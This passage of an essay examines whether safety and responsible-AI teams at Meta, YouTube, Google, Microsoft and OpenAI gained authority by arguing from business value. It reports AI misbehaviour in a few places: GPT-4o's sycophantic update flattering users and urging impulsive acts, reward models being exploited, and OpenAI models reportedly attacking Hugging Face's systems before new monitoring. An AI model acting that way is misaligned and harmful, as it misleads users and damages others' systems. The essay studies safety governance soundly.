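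The boycott therefore got YouTube's safety staff resources that they might otherwise have waited years for. It also influenced what they worked on. An advertiser is satisfied once its ad no longer appears beside an extremist video, even if the video stays up, and many of YouTube's changes concerned which videos could earn money.

In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers joined a boycott of Facebook called Stop Hate for Profit. Zuckerberg told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough", and they did return. Facebook had millions of smaller customers, and its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. However, the company agreed to an outside audit of its brand-safety controls. That September, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter also accepted common definitions of harmful content from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which advertisers had set up in 2019.

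Advertisers' worries also affected which frauds Meta's staff pursued. Reuters found that the company rated scam ads a "low severity" problem in 2022 and told staff to focus mainly on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands. These scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, who had no such reason to complain about scams using invented companies.

However, serving advertisers didn't protect a team from layoffs. Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023. A planning document for the first half of 2023 recorded that the company had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' concerns about brand rights. If departments gain power from the money they help bring in, this team should have been among the more secure. Meta also limited safety staff's use of computing power, which it wanted for AI and virtual reality, and told them only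 to "keep the lights on". Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

Twitter is a stronger test of the brand-safety argument, because the threatened loss of advertising revenue happened there. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within days. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the company, by then called X, had cut its trust-and-safety staff by about 30% and its trust-and-safety engineers by 80%. Many advertisers left. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, and that November he publicly and crudely told companies boycotting X to go away. Advertisers had other reasons to leave, including Musk's own posts. Still, a safety team that had warned of lost revenue would have been right, but the warning wouldn't have helped the team, because the owner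 was willing to lose the money.

In August 2024, X sued the advertisers' alliance and several of its members, alleging an illegal boycott. The alliance closed within days, and its parent body said the case had drained its resources. Individual companies can still withdraw their ads, but safety staff can no longer cite a common standard backed by the industry's largest customers. *Content Moderation Futures* describes how Meta loosened its own rules in January 2025, when it announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and greatly reduce automated detection and demotion of posts. No advertiser boycott on the scale of the one in 2020 followed.

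### Fewer harmful posts, fewer visits

Four months after the 2020 boycott, Facebook's staff reported an experiment that measured how many visits, rather than how much revenue, the company lost by making its news feed safer. They had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be called bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and show them lower in the feed.

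The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. The team then tried an algorithm that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable material in people's feeds, but visits didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

The fall in visits could have been a real loss to users, and a post that people call bad for the world may be accurate news about a disaster. A spokesman said that Facebook never decides on a news feed change solely by its effect on time spent. But several employees told the reporters that they often had to show that a proposed solution wouldn't reduce growth. In this experiment, the team itself replaced the version that reduced visits, so it appears to have had almost no room to give up visits for safety.

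Facebook accepted a larger change that month as an emergency measure. As false claims about the presidential election spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

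### What earlier success was worth

Five years apart, Stone and Rosen both explained that the company had always meant a successful measure to be temporary. They may both have been telling the truth. If so, the China team could use its results to show managers that a crackdown worked, but had no right to continue it on that basis.

The China team's success may even have counted against it. Colleagues usually accept a corporate security team more readily as it improves, because break-ins become rarer and its controls interfere less with their work. But an ad-enforcement team that gets better at finding fraudsters removes more paying customers. When the problem in China stood at 19%, it was a risk that staff described in presentations. Once they had cut it to 9%, the enforcement was costing Meta up to $1.8 billion a year, which executives could hardly miss when planning the next year's revenue.

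This makes carry-over especially difficult for trust-and-safety teams, because a good record wins them a more expensive measure only if somebody values the record more than the revenue already lost. At Meta, executives made that judgement, and growth staff were consulted even about small cases. Safety staff could choose which fraudsters to pursue within the limit and report what happened, and their reports sometimes changed a decision, as with the new Chinese agencies. But the largest measure they wanted, verification of every advertiser, came first in places like Taiwan, where regulators had made it more expensive to refuse.

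## What happened to responsible-AI teams that argued from business value?

Unlike Meta's anti-fraud staff, who cost the company money by removing customers, responsible-AI teams mostly take up a company's time. They might ask an engineer to test a model on more groups of people, or a product manager to delay a launch for three weeks while somebody collects better data. Nobody can say exactly how much such a delay will save, so the teams have tried several ways of arguing for it.

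*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff said their teams were understaffed and had to keep to product groups' timetables, which left time for only superficial tests. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups tended to support it even less than large companies.

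About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who care about an issue tend to think their employer neglects it, so some of these complaints would probably turn up at any company. The review also found progress, with studies since about 2023 reporting more dedicated jobs, internal rules and routine testing for bias.

### Four arguments for the work

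Deng and colleagues identified four arguments that staff use to win support: the work needn't take much effort, it brings long-term profit and protects the company's reputation, users want it, and the law requires it or soon will.

Staff who argue from effort don't promise profit. They offer engineers tools that fit into their existing routine and explain what the results mean. In Redwood Research's model, this gets more safety for the same sacrifice. But a tool only makes it easier to find a problem, and fixing the problem may still take a lot of work. In *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023), one engineer said that complaints about fairness usually meant rebuilding a model "from the ground-up", because the fault lay in the data. Practitioners can also easily misuse such tools. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, many ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without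 understanding them, then picked some to justify the model.

Many staff rely heavily on arguments about profit and reputation, telling leaders that responsible AI keeps customers' trust, strengthens the brand and prevents legal trouble later. Deng and colleagues warn that relying too much on these arguments can reduce the work to branding. Some of the studies they reviewed describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when they suited the business. Staff in many studies thought that arguments about profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

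The staff may be right that the argument caused the superficial compliance, but interviews can't establish this. A team whose managers already care about harm has little need to talk about profit, so the teams that talk about profit most may work for companies that would have done little anyway. Surveys by Mayer and colleagues did compare different kinds of argument, and found that economic language made no difference either way.

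Regulation seems to influence companies more than arguments from business value do, particularly companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Laws that haven't yet taken effect can also lead companies to write policies and hire people. A product manager at an energy company told Varanasi and Goyal that nobody on the team really believed in responsible AI. The product manager took it on when a future compliance requirement appeared likely, because "somebody had to do it".

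But a company can satisfy a law with committees and documents that change very little. Legal scholars call this "symbolic compliance". Several studies found that companies in finance, health care and human resources had formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### Explanations and street lights

The argument from user demand is the most directly commercial of the four because it concerns money the company could earn soon. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, of work on explainability, which means helping people understand how a model reached its answer. In both, the work won support inside companies once staff could show that customers wanted more transparent systems. Because customers were already asking, staff didn't have to convince anyone that the company's reputation might suffer in five years.

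Customers and the company may both want explanations for reasons that have little to do with safety. Varanasi and Goyal interviewed 23 people at ten organisations in the spring of 2022. One, a research director helping teams at a large technology company make their models explainable, worried that the whole field was "largely an exercise in persuasion" and that the company's real message to customers was "please buy our software". In finance, a user-experience researcher's team added many explanations to a model for the sake of transparency, then found that they made users trust it more than they should. If customers like the explanations, a safety team that wants to remove some will have to argue against the demand that got them built.

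Another team in the same study lost a safety measure because its clients didn't want it. The team, at a company that built AI models for the energy sector, was developing one to automate street lighting. It proposed giving priority to areas with more crime, where a blackout would be more dangerous. The clients replied that people in those areas would only vandalise the lights again, and that repairs would pile up. The team tried several times, but the clients either gave its requests a low priority or took extremely long to approve them. The proposal went into the backlog, and the team stopped pursuing it.

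The clients' objection had some merit, since a repair crew that keeps returning to the same broken lights has less time for the rest of the city. But the people who would have to walk home in the dark weren't the customers, and the team had no rule that required anyone to consider them. Safer street lighting lost out because customers objected, just as explainability gained priority because customers wanted it.

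### Asking product managers for time

In most companies, a responsible-AI team has to persuade a product manager before it can persuade a customer. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about how technology companies put ethical principles into practice. All but four worked or had worked on responsible AI, or studied or advised on it. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal authority and had to win over colleagues one at a time.

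Product managers had the power because they brought together the people and money a product needed and decided whether there was time for anything else. Senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. If an ethics team had no money for a new dataset or a fairness test, it tried to get the product group to pay. A former engineer said that no vice president wanted to support a team that was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

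This helps explain why ethics staff adopted commercial language. One of them, whom the study calls Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product", and found that everyone could support that. This approach is sensible when a fairer model is also more accurate. A colleague in trust and safety said engineers often feared that ethical changes would make their models less accurate, but that he hadn't seen this happen in practice.

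Arguing from business value helps less when the best advice is not to build something. Several interviewees recalled cases where the solution was to leave AI out of a feature. Someone who has promised to improve a product will find it awkward to recommend that.

A doctoral student called James faced a stricter version of the commercial test as an intern at a large company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team studied whether adding friction to the company's AI products would make them more responsible. To persuade managers, the team had to find evidence that "throttling" activity would lose the company less money than leaving it alone. James said such evidence was nearly impossible to get, and he never saw any while he was there.

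A rule like that can reject even measures that would save more than they cost. Suppose that throttling the harmful feature would cost $1 million in lost advertising this quarter and have a 20% chance of preventing a scandal that would cost $10 million. On average it would save $2 million, twice its cost. But the company can measure the lost advertising within weeks, whereas nobody can prove that the chance is 20% rather than 5%, so managers who insist on proof will leave the feature as it is.

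Frequent reorganisations made things worse. James had three bosses in three months, and other staff lost relationships they had spent a long time building with product teams. This is a serious problem for carry-over, because when the company moves a product manager the team has helped, the team has to start again with somebody who owes it no favours.

Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and drawn from acquaintances, but the finding fits the interviews, in which staff described having to search for the influential person on each product team.

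### What helped

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations to find out what helps responsible-AI work take hold. Eleven of the 26 were volunteering for the work outside their official jobs. Most organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators, and staff used this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about...?"

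Companies mostly measured their responsible-AI teams on work that brought in revenue, so some teams argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards, which is often true. But people said that mostly organisational changes had helped. Some companies set up internal review boards, let staff take concerns to senior management, held product teams to earlier commitments, or rewarded employees for taking risks for the public good.

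In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and the company set up a full-time team only after seeing the results. These cases are the closest these studies come to showing carry-over. The volunteers proved their worth and gained resources, though some put their careers at risk. But a company can pay for a new team without giving it any say over a profitable product.

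Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where they asked participants to redesign an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. They also wanted the company to start by asking whether it should build a system at all. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their enthusiasm isn't surprising. But their request for a right to stop projects is more telling, because many of their colleagues in industry were trying to improve their business case.

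A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed already worked under a weaker rule of this kind. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any use the assessment classed as sensitive. Staff generally liked this, partly because it brought in expert reviewers while the design was still easy to change.

Employers look for people who can make a business case. Rismani and Moon (2023) examined 79 job advertisements and interviewed 14 practitioners for *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*. The advertisements for managers asked for strong business acumen, and the practitioners stressed the ability to persuade. As with the CISOs, companies may be choosing people already comfortable with the commercial argument.

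Most of the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed concerns older AI that makes predictions or sorts things into categories, and few studies cover generative AI. The reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and the stakes may change how companies treat this work. Some of the best evidence so far on what happened when generative AI arrived comes from journalists' reporting on Google and Microsoft.

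### Google calls Bard an experiment

Google pushed out Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over research. The two had led its ethical AI team. Google then promised to double the number of people working on AI ethics. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and hurried to put generative AI into their main products.

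*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, suggested to the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored each product in several categories before release. Child safety still required 100%, but for fairness, Gennai said, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, instead of 99.

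Engineers in the study by Ali and colleagues wanted a numerical threshold. When ethics staff recommended a fairness test, engineers would ask, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" A threshold gives engineers a clear target and can work as a release condition, but managers can also lower it in a hurry without abolishing the test. At Google, many products didn't face an ethics review at all. Two employees said reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children.

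Before Google launched its chatbot, Bard, an employee who asked it how to land a plane regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. Another employee said its answers about scuba diving could have caused serious injury or death. In March 2023, members of Gennai's team said in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. According to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled them. *The New York Times*, in an article reprinted by Communications Today, reported that she removed the reviewers' recommendation and played down the risks.

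Gennai disputed this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the reviewers' list, then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided on a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also told the *Times* that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

These accounts differ over what Gennai did to the document, but in both, the reviewers had no authority to stop the launch. According to employees, Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. According to Gennai, the label also meant the reviewers could list Bard's risks but couldn't recommend against releasing it.

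The reviewers may still have had some effect. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, and a small release with warnings is safer than a large one without them. Some employees thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than rival chatbots. The reviewers' defeat is evidence that a review that depends on managers' goodwill can lose its influence within months when a competitor appears. But the reviewers seem to have argued from harm, not business value, so their defeat isn't evidence against the commercial argument.

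Google and some of its staff gave different accounts of what happened to the work afterwards. The responsible-AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes, in layoffs in January 2023. Staff who worked on ethics and safety told Bloomberg that the company had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and it was still investing in the teams. It also said in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* that it had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early-stage AI projects.

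Both accounts could be accurate. An early review can improve a design while it is still easy to change, and ethics staff at other companies wanted more early reviews. But an early reviewer can't know how the product will respond, a week before launch, to a question about landing a plane.

### Microsoft breaks up its ethics team

Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had raised similar concerns ten months before the dispute over Bard, according to the same *Times* article, quoted in the blog post *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* Microsoft's ethics and society team is a better test of the commercial argument because the team made that argument itself.

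Microsoft's ethics team had about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and other staff in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and the ethics team helped product designers apply them. Its members said they generally tried to support product development. For example, they invented a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how people might misuse a product.

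In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's technology to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team thought this was unfair to artists, but it also made a commercial argument, warning of complaints and bad publicity and saying that the problem needed fixing "before it damages Microsoft's brand". It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to people who searched for their name.

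Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither measure and launched the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI team. So the argument may have led to some changes, but not to the two measures that would have done most to protect artists' income.

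A team that warns of damage to the brand invites managers to weigh that damage against what they hope to earn. When Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with AI, it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Complaints from artists would have had to cost Microsoft an extraordinary amount to outweigh that. If Bing had been worth less, it would have been easier for the team to argue for a delay, even though the harm to artists would have been the same.

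In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told them that the company's chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the team's concern about harm to society. He declined because "the pressures remain the same". He also assured them that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would move into product groups. Five months later, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees.

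Microsoft continued its work on responsible AI. Most of the original team moved to other jobs in the company, and the Office of Responsible AI remained. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in that office and in product groups who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. Ethics staff may also have become more useful by moving closer to engineers, as security staff can.

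The move did change who those staff answered to. An ethicist in a product group works for managers who want the product to launch, and may have nobody outside the group to appeal to. When Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group in 2014, the required security review continued because it was part of the release process. The ethics and society team influenced designs, but Platformer's account describes no launch that needed its approval. Employees said that once the team was gone, Microsoft had no dedicated group to connect its principles closely to product design.

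Microsoft has kept paying people to study how companies neglect responsible AI. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research, and they were free to publish a frank account of the problem. That freedom is a kind of protection that many of the people they write about lack. But their review recommends giving responsible-AI staff explicit authority over decisions, which suggests that more research and better arguments won't be enough.

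## Did OpenAI's safety researchers gain authority when their work improved the product?

Microsoft's ethics team could only warn that ignoring its advice might damage the brand. OpenAI's alignment researchers had a much better commercial argument, because in 2022 they showed that people greatly preferred a model trained with their method to the one OpenAI was already selling. If improving the product gives safety researchers more authority at any company, it should have done so at OpenAI.

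### A small model that beat a large one

The method is training from human feedback. A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. Someone who typed a question into GPT-3 might get back a list of similar questions.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate examples of good answers that about 40 contractors had written. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers.

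The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and repeated this for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second AI model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a contractor would prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

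Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

Finally, the language model answered 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because it could otherwise learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

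OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Larger models cost more to run, so this result was commercially valuable. Ouyang and colleagues also compared models of the same size and tested for several kinds of harm.

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
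| Raters' preference, both models at 175 billion parameters | Raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time |
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising a text | 21%, down from 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers on a standard test | About twice as often |
| Toxic text, when the prompt asked for respect | About 25% less |
| Social bias | No significant improvement |

These measures aren't directly comparable, but the changes a paying customer would notice first were large, while bias hardly changed. When a user asked for something harmful, training prioritized helpfulness, although raters judging the finished models were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Refusals would sometimes disappoint customers, and Ouyang and colleagues left to future work the difficult decision of when a model should refuse.

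The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at first on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when its developers make it safer. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in, and raters liked the answers just as much.

Researchers at Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI, found the tax even less of a problem. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest interventions didn't harm the performance of large models and brought more benefit as models grew. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that for large models the tax could turn into a gain. Models trained to be harmless as well as helpful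 were still very helpful, and were much harder to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained only to help.

A company doesn't need a safety budget for a measure that has no alignment tax, meaning that it doesn't make the model less capable. But the finding that there was no such tax covers techniques that teach a model to behave as people want. A company can't assume that it also applies to six months of testing, or to research on models that don't exist yet.

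### How much was the work worth?

Some people who worried about advanced AI thought the method had been too useful. They argued that it removed an obstacle to selling language models, and so brought dangerous AI closer. Paul Christiano, who had led the OpenAI team developing the method until he left at the start of 2021, answered them in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

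Christiano argued that researchers needed to put basic solutions into practice before they could study how those solutions fail. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed the method eventually. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

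One commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The commenter credited the method with most of that success and estimated that ChatGPT had brought in an extra $10 billion of AI investment. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, and that the public hadn't realised how good language models already were.

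Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it had seemed. The commenter was counting all AI investment, estimating it at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to a total of that size. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. But they still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to human feedback. The commenter cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without human feedback, but was relying on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

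The dispute matters for the researchers' power because a company depends less on people whose work it could have got elsewhere. If Christiano is right, OpenAI would have had nearly as good a product without them. If the commenter is right, the researchers had been commercially vital but might not stay so. Anthropic was soon using the method too. Within OpenAI, according to Christiano, some of his team began applying the research to products and later became a separate team. As strategic contingencies theory would predict, the alignment researchers had made themselves easier to do without by sharing what they knew.

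### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning an AI system smarter than all humans combined. No such system existed, so the team had no product to sell. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had been one of two team leads on InstructGPT. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the computing power researchers need to train and test models.

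Nobody has shown that InstructGPT's success influenced OpenAI's leaders when they made this promise. The promise does match carry-over almost exactly, because a researcher who had helped to improve the product was now promised an enormous budget for work that wouldn't improve it soon. But the leaders also said publicly that superintelligence might cause human extinction, which gave them another reason to make it.

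The team never got anything close to 20%, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. One of them said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the figure. Measured against the computing power that the company had secured by July 2023, it could have meant any of these:

| Possible meaning | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
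|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A fifth, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

The promised computing power would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the total tripled, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

According to Tech Brew's summary, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had actually received about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. On the most generous interpretation, 2% in the first year was consistent with the promise because most of the computing power was still to come. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the first year was over.

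Kahn's sources said that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter and that researchers could ask for more during the quarter, but senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's extra requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, a research vice president, delivered the decisions, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make them. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

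The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. But Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over its computing power.

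That is the most direct evidence on whether improving the product gave OpenAI's safety researchers authority, and it is discouraging. Leike had a better claim than Sutskever to credit for InstructGPT, yet their team seems to have relied on Sutskever's standing as a co-founder. When Sutskever fell out with Altman, Leike's record of improving the product wasn't enough to get the team its chips.

The evidence is limited because the sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Chips were also scarce, and managers may have turned down many requests from other teams. If they refused every team equally often, the Superalignment team wasn't out of favour, though it was the only one OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power.

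Leike confirmed part of the account under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was in a position to know about the shortage, and others supported his claim. His explanation for it is an interpretation, though a natural one for someone whose requests kept being refused while the company launched products.

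According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" and emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

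There is a reasonable case for this approach, since researchers can learn a lot from real models and theories about imaginary ones often turn out to be wrong. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took seriously the possible benefits of moving the researchers, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But testing the next model also helps the company to release it, and research on superintelligence doesn't, so OpenAI's new emphasis favoured the safety work that was easier to justify commercially.

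### An update that users liked

By early 2025, OpenAI was spending much less time even on the tests its releases depend on. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes got less than a week with a new model, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One current tester called this reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also reported a cut from months to days. Asked about the report, OpenAI pointed to the latest version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

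If a safety team automates a test that used to take a month, it may find the same problems in a day. The team could then use the saved time to look for other problems, or managers could use it to launch sooner. A team that has promised to speed up releases will find it hard to insist on using that time for more testing.

Two weeks after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon regretted. The new version of the model, which then ran ChatGPT, was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

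In an unusually candid explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced its model's sycophancy partly to training from human feedback. Among other changes, it had started rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. A man who writes that he is about to send his boss a furious resignation letter, for example, may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that cheers him on, and the model learns to give more answers like it. OpenAI thought that this signal, together with the other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

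Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. Staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

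Testers were uneasy about the update but users liked it, and OpenAI chose to launch it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI described the testers as experienced model designers, so they may not have belonged to a safety team. Their concern was also vague, and a company that held back every update because somebody disliked its tone would release very little. Still, the testers had only an impression to set against numbers showing users' approval, much like the responsible-AI interns and staff who couldn't prove what a delay would save.

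OpenAI's rules weakened the testers' position. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used tests for problems such as deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release. The sycophantic model harmed users who liked it, without anyone misusing it.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to doing so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This gave the people who examine how a model behaves more leverage. They gained it because a public failure had embarrassed the company, not because they had made money for it. Microsoft's security staff had gained leverage the same way in 2002.

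Restoring the old model was a fairly easy decision, since the company had a replacement ready and users were complaining. A harder case would be an update that increased ChatGPT's daily users and drew few complaints but still worried the testers. Under the new rule, the testers could ask OpenAI to withhold it, but the company would still have to decide whether their impressions were serious enough to justify doing so.

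### Two reorganisations and a pause

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

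A leader in charge of both safety and product work can make researchers fix a problem without negotiating with another department. But a safety researcher who loses an argument, like the ethicists in Microsoft's product groups, may have nobody else to appeal to.

A second change is disputed. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded, at the end of July, its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Both agreed that senior staff within existing teams were now responsible for particular risks, such as biological weapons and hacking. Nobody appears to have lost their job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that no single team now had a full view of the risks, but later added OpenAI's reply that the staff responsible for them all reported to Jain.

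A weakness of this arrangement is that each specialist might reasonably approve a model whose combined abilities are worrying. For example, the model might be slightly below the danger level for both hacking and improving other AI systems. Somebody has to be responsible for noticing such combinations, and under the new arrangement it would presumably be Jain.

Yet within days of that reorganisation, OpenAI paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, and delayed its wider release. It did so because Astra was significantly better than earlier models at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because its own models had recently attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another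 AI company, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models added about 20% to the computing power required. This is an alignment tax, and it is much larger than the 1–2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received. The percentages measure different things, but both show how much computing power OpenAI was willing to give up for safety at the time.

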